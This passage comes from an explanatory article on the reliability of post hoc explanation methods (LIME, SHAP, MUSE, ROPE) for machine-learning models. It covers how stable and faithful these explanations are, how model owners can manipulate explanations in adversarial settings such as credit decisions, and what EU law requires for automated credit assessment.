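| Lowest median rank correlation with the original | 0.979 | 0.986 |

The median overlap of the top three features was 1.0 for both methods under every coding, so a reader who only wanted the main reasons would notice little difference. But someone comparing the size of age's contribution with another feature's could reach a different conclusion.

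The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the coding, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by much more than sampling noise. A bank that checks only whether its decisions stay the same when data processing changes would miss these changes in the explanation.

The change in SHAP's attribution wasn't necessarily an error, because the forest's input had changed too. With three bands of equal width, the forest treated everyone under about 41 as if they were 29. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP's result is exactly what it would give for the unchanged model if the case and background both had the rounded ages. LIME's smaller change may be due to its noise, or to a linear surrogate that smooths over the steps between bands, so it isn't evidence that LIME handles coding better.

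LIME's usual measure of fit, R², did not reveal the problem either. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every coding. To test the effect of coding, an analyst has to recompute the explanation under each reasonable coding, compare the changes with those between random seeds, and record the coding with the result. For images, the equivalent test is to vary how LIME divides the picture into patches.

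### Resampling the data for MUSE

The 2019 MUSE experiments measured fidelity, length, cover and overlap, but did not test whether a new sample of patients would produce the same rules. An analyst can test this by sampling the existing cases with replacement to make, say, 20 new datasets of the original size, then running the search on each with the same black-box labels and settings.

Some rules may disappear because of the frequency threshold. In the depression data, the minimum is 330 patients, and a clause true of 340 would fall below it in more than a quarter of the new datasets.

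Anyone testing whether an explanation repeats should compare both the rules and the labels they give. Suppose a bank branch has 1,000 customers, and all but one have either a long history, a stable job and low debt, or none of the three. The exception has a long history but no stable job and high debt, so the bank declines her. Rules about job match every decision, while rules about history would wrongly approve her. If each new dataset is made by drawing 1,000 customers with replacement, about 37% of the datasets will leave her out, and in those the two sets of rules fit equally well. The search could then return rules about history that share nothing with the original rules about job. Both sets give the same label to 999 of the 1,000 customers, but a customer who asks for the reason behind a decision could be given either history or job.

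### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use more samples and report the variation that remains. Hwang and colleagues recommend describing the results of several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. A bank could report, for example, that debt was the top feature in four runs out of five. Indices such as k-stability summarize many runs in one number. Conti and colleagues found that theirs changed little with fewer runs, though on one dataset five runs made the features look better separated than they were.

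Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP attach an interval to each weight. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) describes BayesLIME and its SHAP counterpart, BayesSHAP. BayesLIME starts by assuming that the surrogate's weights are probably near zero. It treats the gap between the surrogate and the black box as random noise, with more noise for distant perturbations. It then uses the perturbations to update its starting assumption, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight. The centre of that range is the weight that ridge regression would give.

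For the loan applicant's job, a 95% interval would be about 0.23 ± 0.04 with 100 perturbations and 0.23 ± 0.006 with 5,000. Neither includes 0.40, the amount she would lose without the job. The interval narrows around the weight for the chosen kernel width, so it doesn't show whether that width was suitable.

Other methods choose perturbations differently. GLIME draws most of them near the case, and DLIME takes them from clusters of real cases. EAGLE keeps BayesLIME's surrogate but chooses perturbations that are close to the case and should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Chugh and colleagues, who developed EAGLE, compared the methods on 50 cases per dataset, with 500 model queries per explanation. The first three numeric columns give the average overlap of the top five features between runs.

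| Method | COMPAS | German credit | ImageNet photographs | Seconds per explanation (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 14.6 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| DLIME | 0.41 | 0.12 | – | 0.04 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 8.2 |

On the two tables, BayesLIME was no more stable than LIME. EAGLE was more stable, but in the 8.2 seconds it needed, LIME could have tried over 30,000 perturbations instead of 500. EAGLE's extra computation is therefore easier to justify when each query to the model is slow or expensive. DLIME's scores are puzzling because a method with no random step would score 1. Something in the version tested must have varied between runs. EAGLE's own designers made the comparison.

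For SHAP, an analyst can summarise the background data with k-means, which replaces the individual cases with typical ones. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs but moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the random benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background cases were chosen at random.

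The easiest way to make an explanation repeat is to fix the random seed, which lets an auditor reproduce the numbers later. But suppose the loan applicant's explanation uses 100 perturbations and one of the 15% of seeds that wrongly rank her credit history above her job. Every rerun with that seed will return the same wrong order, with a rank correlation of 1 and complete overlap, so an auditor could detect the mistake only by trying other seeds.

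## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can be the same on every run and still describe the model incorrectly. An analyst can check for this by measuring fidelity on cases that were not used to produce the explanation. She can also run the method on a glass-box model to see whether it recovers effects she already knows. Another test is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes.

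### What each test can miss

A fidelity score depends on which cases are tested. The credit history rule that fitted every customer at the bank branch would also fit customers from that branch held back for testing, but it matches the model for only four of the eight types of applicant. The analyst therefore also needs to test the explanation on cases from another place, period or group. Even if it matches the model perfectly on these new cases, it can name the wrong features if they are still correlated with the ones the model uses. A fidelity score should also be compared with a baseline, since answering "deny" for everyone matches the model for six of the eight types.

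An analyst can check an explanation of a glass-box model against the right answer, but such a model needs no explanation. In the 2016 test, LIME recovered over 90% of the important words on simple review classifiers, but it could still fail on a model with more interactions. The analyst also has to decide which true effect to compare the explanation with, because it can match only one when they differ. In the loan model, the effect of a stable job is 0.40 for the approved applicant if she loses it, 0.20 on average over all applicants, and 0.15 as a Shapley value.

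The result of a removal test depends on what value replaces the removed feature. Setting the approved applicant's job to 0 lowers her score by 0.40. Some tests use the feature's average instead, which here is 0.5, a value no applicant has. That lowers her score by only 0.20. Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If the bank accepted either a stable job or a guarantor, removing one of them would not change the score of an applicant who had both.

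Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids strange inputs by training a new model without the features in question. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) points out that people often use post hoc explanations because they lack the access to the model that retraining requires. Retraining can also hide what the original model relied on. If the bank's records contain a copy of the debt column, a new model will do just as well without the original column, even if the old model relied on it.

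### Fidelity on shifted cases

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, the 2020 paper that introduced ROPE, tested LIME, SHAP and MUSE on new groups of people, and all three lost fidelity. It used records of 31,000 bail defendants from two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. It produced each explanation from one group, such as the defendants in one state, and tested that explanation on the other group. The main results are for a five-layer neural network. Each entry below gives fidelity on the original group, fidelity on the new group, and the relative change.

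| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 (−19%) | 0.68 → 0.57 (−16%) | 0.81 → 0.69 (−15%) |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 (−13%) | 0.67 → 0.59 (−12%) | 0.83 → 0.68 (−18%) |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 (−21%) | 0.66 → 0.51 (−23%) | 0.79 → 0.61 (−23%) |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 (−3%) | 0.57 → 0.57 (0%) | 0.70 → 0.68 (−3%) |
| ROPE, rules for each cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 (−6%) | 0.73 → 0.71 (−3%) | 0.84 → 0.78 (−7%) |

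The researchers think MUSE lost the most because it relies entirely on the training data. LIME and SHAP also run the model on perturbations, so their explanations reflect some inputs that the original group did not contain. This is plausible, but the study did not test it separately. On the bail data the difference is small, since LIME lost 0.15 and MUSE lost 0.16. The low scores are a bigger concern. Always choosing the more common of two labels would match the network in at least half of the cases, so MUSE's 0.51 on the new school district is no evidence that its rules still described the network.

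LIME and SHAP normally explain one prediction at a time, so the researchers had to turn them into global explanations. They used submodular pick to choose representative cases, then predicted each person's label with the local explanation of the nearest representative. This test is especially hard for SHAP, because its values add up to the model's score only for the case they explain. Suppose we use the approved loan applicant's SHAP values for someone who differs from her only in having no stable job. Subtracting the job's 0.15 leaves a score of 0.65, which predicts approval, but the model gives this person 0.40 and denies the loan. The fidelity figures for LIME and SHAP are therefore weak evidence of how well either method explains the person it was run on.

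Himabindu Lakkaraju was the lead author of both the MUSE and ROPE papers, so she had no obvious reason to make MUSE look bad, though she did have an interest in good results for ROPE.

To make a linear explanation stay accurate under small shifts, ROPE finds the shift of each case that most increases the explanation's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. For rules, it samples shifts of each case and counts a disagreement if the black box labels any shifted version differently from the rule. It therefore favours rules about groups of cases whose black-box labels don't change under small shifts.

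ROPE's single linear model had the smallest relative drop in fidelity, but its fidelity was already low before the shift. On the school data it scored 0.57 in both districts, the same as LIME after its drop. The version of ROPE that clusters the cases and then fits rules to each cluster is more convincing, because it had the highest fidelity before and after the shift on all three datasets.

The researchers also simulated shifts in data with two to ten features. When they changed the correlations between features, MUSE lost the most fidelity, closely followed by LIME and SHAP, while ROPE lost less than 10%. When they changed the features' averages, LIME and SHAP did almost as well as ROPE, but even small changes reduced MUSE's fidelity. The labels in these simulations were random, so the network had only noise to learn. The results may not apply to networks that have learned a real pattern.

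Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Equi-explanation Maps*, also used all three methods as baselines for a method of their own, E-Map. It divides the range of feature values into boxes, merges boxes in which the model behaves similarly, and gives each merged region a set of linear weights. On small heart-disease and diabetes datasets, with four regions or representative cases per explanation, average fidelity over four classifiers was:

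| Explanation | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with submodular pick | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| E-Map | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The 500 test points were spread evenly across the whole range of feature values, so many were probably unlike the real data. This suits E-Map, which describes that whole range. Its explanations also contain about five times as many numbers.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared E-Map with MUSE only in a study of ten students. The students were 8.5% better at predicting the classifier's label with MUSE, but 46% better at naming the main features for a group of cases with E-Map. The correct answers for the second task came from LIME, so that result measures agreement with LIME. LIME's global version had the lowest fidelity in the same paper.

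### Models with known effects

The ROPE paper also tests whether each method can recover a model with known weights or rules. Logistic regressions and rule sets were trained on one group of bail defendants, then explained using data from the other group. For a single logistic regression, the distance between the explanation's weights and the true coefficients was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE. For a rule set, MUSE recovered 4.39 of the original rules on average, and ROPE recovered 6.23.

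Comparing coefficients is unfair to standard SHAP because even exact SHAP values for a linear model differ from the model's coefficients. The MUSE result is easier to interpret because both MUSE and ROPE produce rules.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine, a glass-box model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. They compared its exact ranking of the features with rankings from LIME and SHAP. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

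| Method | Model explained | Samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | the glass-box model | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP | the glass-box model | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | the glass-box model | any number tested | about 0.626 | 81% |
| Tree SHAP | boosted trees | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

The samples appear to be people whose explanations the researchers averaged, since Tree SHAP draws no random subsets. If so, Kernel SHAP's ranking improved because the average included more people, not because each person's explanation became more accurate. The Tree SHAP score combines errors in the explanations with any real difference between the models, because the boosted trees are a different model and may rank the features differently.

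LIME's top ten features had an overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, so the two lists shared about six features. More samples did not increase the overlap, so the gap probably comes from what LIME measures rather than from noise. Binning is one possible cause, because LIME compares each value with the average of the other bins, while the glass-box model has an exact curve.

These results support Kernel SHAP over LIME for ranking features across a population, at least for this model. They don't show that either method explains individuals correctly, because errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose debt determines the score for half of a bank's applicants and history determines it for the other half, by equal amounts. A method that gave every applicant the wrong one of these two reasons would still get both averages right. Each person's attributions can also be checked against an additive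 glass-box model, but the audit tested only the global rankings.

Amoukou and Brunel tested individual cases. They also proved that when features are independent and the model consists of separate linear pieces, Shapley values can give credit to features not used by the piece that applies to the case. They ran experiments on LIME but did not prove a similar theorem for it.

In the simplest experiment in the R-LOCO paper, the model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. It never uses x₅. The researchers set x₆ aside and measured what share of the two active features each method ranked in its top two. The share was 41% for Shapley values, 53% for LIME, and 97% for R-LOCO, the researchers' own method. R-LOCO measures how much prediction error rises without each feature, groups cases with similar results, and averages within each group.

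The figure for Shapley values is suspiciously low, because guessing among the five remaining features would find 40% of the active ones. With features spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the experiment, the top two by Shapley value should include about 80% of them. An active feature gets three times as much credit as an inactive one of the same size. When x₆ is negative, for example, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.75x₁ and that of x₃ is 0.25x₃, since x₃ changes the average output only if it is added before x₆. Something other than the Shapley formula probably lowered the score.

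The theorem holds regardless of that experiment. If x₁ = 0.1 and x₃ = 0.9, the inactive x₃ gets a credit of 0.225 and the active x₁ gets 0.075. This is the wrong answer for a user who wants to know which features the model is using for this case. The credit for x₃ does make sense if the user is asking how the case differs from the average, because the average includes cases where the model uses x₃. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that a "ground truth explanation" is difficult to define.

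### Removing the features said to matter

An overconfident model can make a removal test useless for comparing explanations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained three classifiers to predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. They replaced the top k features with their averages and calculated

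1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

For a boosted-tree model, the score was about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the researchers removed three features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, which made its predictions change by about the same amount whatever they removed. The score would also stay the same if three features drove the predictions and both methods had found them. Either way, the test can't show which explanation is better.

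The paper also interprets the formula backwards. A score near 1 means that the prediction hardly changed. For the neural network, removing the top three features gave a score of 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP, so the prediction changed by less than 2% on average for LIME's features and by 16% for SHAP's. The paper nevertheless treats LIME's score as evidence that its three features are important. It then averages this score with a measure of stability to get a "Trust Score", which therefore rewards explanations whose top features have little effect.

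A removal test can also favour a method that defines importance in the same way as the test. Amoukou and Brunel set the top features to zero in real datasets and measured how much the model's errors increased. R-LOCO, which ranks features by how much error rises without them, beat every other method on a diabetes dataset. LIME and SHAP explain the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement, since it may be ordinary for one feature and impossible for another, such as body weight.

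### When methods disagree

Analysts rarely have a known model to test against, so many compare several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

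Of the 25, 24 said that the sizes of the numbers from different methods can't be compared directly. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. One is a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

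Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can conflict even when each is calculated correctly, because they measure different things. In the earlier variation on the loan model, where a stable job helps only if debt is low, SHAP gave the job a value of zero, while LIME gave it a negative weight at the default kernel width and a positive weight at a very narrow one.

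LIME can also give conflicting explanations when only its settings change. When Amoukou and Brunel halved its kernel width on German credit data, 20% of the weights changed sign. An analyst who finds a conflict should first change the seed to rule out sampling noise, then compare what each method measures, including its background data or kernel width. If two methods are supposed to measure the same thing and their results still conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

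Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that their explanations are correct. Both run the model on inputs that may not resemble real cases, so the same strange output can distort both explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This changes the model, so it can't show which explanation of an existing model was right. It might still be useful if it led to a model with fewer interactions, since interactions made the loan explanations diverge.

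### Formal objections to SHAP rankings

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They show that, for some models and cases, a feature irrelevant to the prediction can have a non-zero Shapley value or rank above a relevant feature, and a relevant feature can have a value of zero.

Their argument relies on a strict definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's label whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if leaving out any of its values would break that guarantee.

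The loan model illustrates the first problem. An applicant with low debt but no stable job is denied whatever her debt and history, so her debt is irrelevant to the denial. With all eight types as the background, SHAP assigns −0.375 to her job and 0.125 to her debt. When her job is unknown, learning that her debt is low raises the average approval rate from 25% to 50%. The 0.125 is therefore correct as a measure of debt's effect on average approval, but it would mislead a reader who took it as part of the reason for the denial.

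*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that using Shapley values in high-risk areas will inevitably lead people to overlook important features, but the mathematical results prove only that misleading cases exist, not that they are common in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the earlier argument depended on listing every possible function, which is feasible only for a few features. Still, the credit-card interviews showed that people do misread attributions, so the objection is a good reason not to call a SHAP ranking a ranking of reasons.

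*Explainability is NOT a Game* also reports little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the SHAP software's output. For small models, Kernel SHAP can use every subset of features, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. The two calculations may have used different value functions. An average over every possible combination of feature values can differ greatly from an average over a background sample in which some combinations are rare.

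The critics propose a different measure of importance that gives no credit to irrelevant features. It would suit an applicant who asks what guaranteed her denial, but it would not show how far each feature moved her score from the average.

### Using a glass-box model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that it is better to avoid black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of predictions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which ones. On the bail data in the ROPE study, the best of LIME, SHAP and MUSE had a fidelity of 0.79 even before the shift, so it was wrong about the network's prediction for about one defendant in five.

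Rudin also disputes the belief that black boxes are necessarily more accurate. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She points to a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS scores. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a glass-box model performs as well.

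The heart-attack study supports her on accuracy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. After they removed two features that could reveal an existing diagnosis, all ten models had AUROCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The glass-box model had an AUROC of 0.8430, which was within 0.005 of every other model, the margin they had chosen. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate model took over 19 minutes.

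A glass-box model is also easier to edit. With a single threshold, the model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Over five runs, the gap between the sexes averaged 0.128. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 0.043, because other features accounted for much of the difference. Weakening or deleting those terms and also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced it to 0.010. Setting a separate threshold for each sex worked about as well and is also possible with a black box, but with the glass-box model an auditor could read exactly what had changed.

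One reply is that these results come from data that suits simple models. Logistic regression scored 0.8405 in the same study, so complex models had little to add. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, and harder to defend for photographs or long texts, where a model has to work out useful features from pixels or words. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones.

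People can also misunderstand a glass-box model. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. A model with 37 features and many interactions may be too much for a person to keep in mind, even if all of it is open to inspection. Its curves show exactly how it uses each feature, but when features are correlated, how it splits an effect between them may depend on chance in training.

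Rudin's argument about imperfect copies is also weaker against explanations that don't try to copy the model. The statement "She would have been denied without a stable job" is exactly true of the loan model, and a bank can verify it with a single query, though it gives no information about most applicants. An exact SHAP value is likewise a correct answer to a narrow question.

A bank with ordinary tabular records can test Rudin's claim by training a glass-box model on the same data as its black box and comparing their accuracy. If the difference is too small to matter, the bank has little reason to keep the black box and rely on explanations of it. A rejected applicant or an outside auditor can't choose the model, so they have to judge explanations of whichever one the bank uses.

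## Explanations supplied by an interested party

A bank that explains its own model to a rejected applicant benefits if the explanation looks harmless. The bank also chooses how to produce the explanation, and the applicant usually sees only the result. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call this an adversarial context because the two sides have opposing interests. In a cooperative context, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. They point out that much of the research on explanation methods implicitly assumes cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about disputes.

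### The owner's choices

An owner can influence an explanation without falsifying a single number. The table lists the main choices, with their effects in the loan example.

| Choice | Effect in the loan example | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Method | the approved applicant's job gets 0.23 from LIME and 0.15 from SHAP | a method that the reviewer names |
| Background data | her job gets 0.15 against all eight types, and 0 against one declined applicant who also has a stable job | a background that the reviewer selects |
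| Settings | her job's LIME weight runs from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the kernel width | settings fixed before anyone sees the results |
| Output | her history gets 0.10 in the score and 0 in the decision | both explanations |
| Cases shown | applicants with low debt never reveal that a stable job is worth nothing when debt is high | cases that the reviewer draws at random |
| Features named | a LIME list of two features, with a kernel width of 1, leaves out history | the full list of features |

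Coding is another choice, since Patel's age bands changed SHAP's attributions while most decisions stayed the same.

The owner also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data, and the two models agreed on 94% of their predictions. The models' SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient who got the same prediction from both. An owner with several equally accurate models could therefore deploy the one whose explanations suit them best, and even a reviewer who controlled every setting in the table could not undo that choice.

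Explanations can also look reasonable when the model has learned nothing. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

### Harmless-looking explanations

Popoola and Sheppard report in their survey that an owner can deliberately get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP for a model that discriminates.

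Such explanations can change whether people trust a model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students whether they trusted a bail model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender. Of the students who saw this, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw only an explanation with 98% fidelity that omitted both features. The 41 students were split among four groups, so each percentage comes from about ten people, but the difference is very large.

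The result also shows why an owner's fidelity figure is poor reassurance, since rules about correlated features can score just as well.

In a follow-up, six other students from the same pool explored the model interactively with MUSE, which lets users choose the features of interest, such as race. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works in general, but the result suggests that it matters who chooses the features.

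### What a reviewer can do instead

A reviewer, such as an auditor or a regulator, should first get permission to query the deployed model. If the bank offers a copy instead, she should check it against decisions that customers received. If the copy disagreed with the live system on 1% of cases, replaying 300 randomly chosen decisions through the copy would reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. She should get some of those decisions from the customers themselves, because the bank also keeps the records.

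She can then test the bank's reasons. Suppose the bank declines a man with no stable job, high debt and a short credit history, who scores 0.2. With all eight types as the background, SHAP gives −0.05 to his job status, −0.05 to his debt and −0.10 to his history. The bank could truthfully report that his short history lowered his score the most. But a single query shows that with a long history he would score only 0.4, and the model would still decline him.

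If the model takes a protected characteristic such as sex as an input, the reviewer should change that too and see whether the output moves. If it doesn't, the model may still infer sex from correlated features, so she also needs to compare outcomes for real applicants by group. Popoola and Sheppard list several ways to do this:

- Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the bank approves.
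- Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay.
- Predictive parity compares repayment rates among the people approved.

These tests can conflict. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, and 400 of 1,000 in another, and the bank approves exactly those people. It passes the second and third tests, but its approval rates are 60% and 40%, so it fails the first. The reviewer has to decide which test fits the complaint before she looks at the results, or she could choose a convenient answer, just as the owner could.

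The tests also need different data. A lender can easily count its approvals, but it can't tell whether declined applicants would have repaid, so equal opportunity is hard to measure. With 1,000 applicants per group and an approval rate of around 25%, chance can also produce a gap of three or four percentage points in approval rates.

Passing an outcome test doesn't show that a model is fair either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, so approval rates would not reveal that it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

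The reviewer can run LIME, SHAP or MUSE on the deployed model herself, with settings and background data that she chose in advance, and use the results to decide what to query next. If interventional SHAP gives sex a value clearly different from zero, she has a reason to investigate how the model uses it, but she still has to carry out the other tests if the value is zero.

### Published defences

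Researchers have proposed ways to make LIME and SHAP harder to deceive. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated an earlier experiment with COMPAS data in which biased models received harmless-looking explanations. It then tested several combinations of LIME and SHAP on classifiers of varying performance, and some combinations detected bias substantially better than either method alone. A reviewer would need to know which combination to use on a new model, and a model owner who also knew could look for a way around it.

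*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents another defence for LIME and SHAP, designed for auditors who cannot see inside the model. A warning from any such defence is a good reason to investigate, but if there is no warning, the owner may still have used a method the defence cannot detect.

For surrogate models, including MUSE rules, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a different check, which compares the surrogate's fidelity across groups of people. Large differences can be a sign of fairwashing, which means manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. Rules with an overall fidelity of 98% could match the model's predictions for everyone in a majority that makes up 90% of cases, but fail to match them for one in five people in the remaining 10%.

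This check produces false alarms, because an imperfect surrogate will always fit some groups better than others. It can also miss problems, since rules about correlated features can fit every group well. The same paper reports that, in general, nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

### Can an explanation settle a dispute?

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose when the parties are opposed. A person can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so each method reports a particular aspect of the model, and in a dispute the model's owner chooses which one.

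An examiner who wants to check the owner's explanations has to query the model, and Bordt and colleagues argue that she should then ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Even with the source code and training data, she could not determine which of several reasonable explanations is correct. They conclude that if society won't give the owner any discretion, it has to forbid the black box and require a glass-box or otherwise constrained model.

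Customers who have no direct access to the model could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can take a very large number of queries, especially when there are many features. Each explanation applies only near one case, so two explanations can contradict each other only if they apply to some of the same cases. If each explanation covered only people with identical answers to 20 yes/no questions, and all combinations of answers were equally common, fewer than 100 of 10,000 customers would match any other customer.

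One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator could prescribe the method, the settings and the background data. Nobody would have to prove that the prescribed version is the only correct one, just as accounting rules can limit a company's discretion without being the only reasonable rules. This would settle most of the choices in the table, but the owner would still choose the model and its features.

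Some explanations are also easy to verify. One query to the model can check whether "You would have been approved with low debt" is true. The model's owner can still choose which true statement to make. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a credit dataset with 20 features. A bank could pick one that avoids mentioning a sensitive feature. A reviewer therefore has to check the explanation the bank offers and also ask about the changes that interest her.

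Explanations might also make an audit more efficient. *XAudit* (2022) reports that they significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed in experiments, although the worst cases were much less encouraging. *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations for future work, but they are the main worry when the model's owner supplies the explanations. The result is more relevant to an auditor who produces the explanations herself. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods.

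Their argument is therefore strongest against treating a model owner's attributions as proof. It is a weaker reason for an applicant to refuse an explanation when she has no other information, since even a selective explanation may reveal that the bank has the wrong data about her.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* what evidence would be strong enough to overturn a decision. Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. She can reasonably suspect a mistake, but they show that such a conflict with common sense only establishes an error somewhere near her case, so the model may still be right about her.

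They identify three better kinds of evidence. One is that other models disagree about her, even though the data and theory support them equally well. Another is that the bank has a fact about her wrong, and correcting it changes the decision. The third is relevant information she can supply that the model never considered.

The loan model shows how the second kind works. An applicant with a stable job and a long history scores 0.4 if the bank records her debt as high. If she proves it is low and the bank reruns the model, she scores 0.8. The bank then has to approve her or explain why it does not trust its own model. To make this possible, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data used about them and query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs.

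Their argument assumes that the bank wants to make correct decisions by its own standards, and they leave truly adversarial cases for future work. A bank that doesn't want to find its mistakes may resist all three kinds of evidence, so the applicant may need a regulator or a court to compel it.

### Duties under EU law

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unsettled whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered the question in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release about its judgment of 27 February 2025, summarises what such a company must provide to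 the customer.

The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

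Direct queries fit the Court's suggestion about changes in the data much better than attributions, which don't show what a change would do. A list of SHAP values alone may therefore not be enough to follow that suggestion, although the press release doesn't mention any particular explanation method.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. It also argues that data protection rights are weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful. The words "actually applied" partly address the second point. If an applicant can show that the bank's explanation names the wrong features, she can argue that the bank has not met its duty, even if the decision turns out to be correct.

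The GDPR right to contest covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores. They also say that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to query the model with alternative inputs, and that an explanation from a method like LIME is not an adequate effort to comply. The Court's 2025 press release contains no claim that strong. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, will give borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a credit assessment merely involves automated processing of their data.

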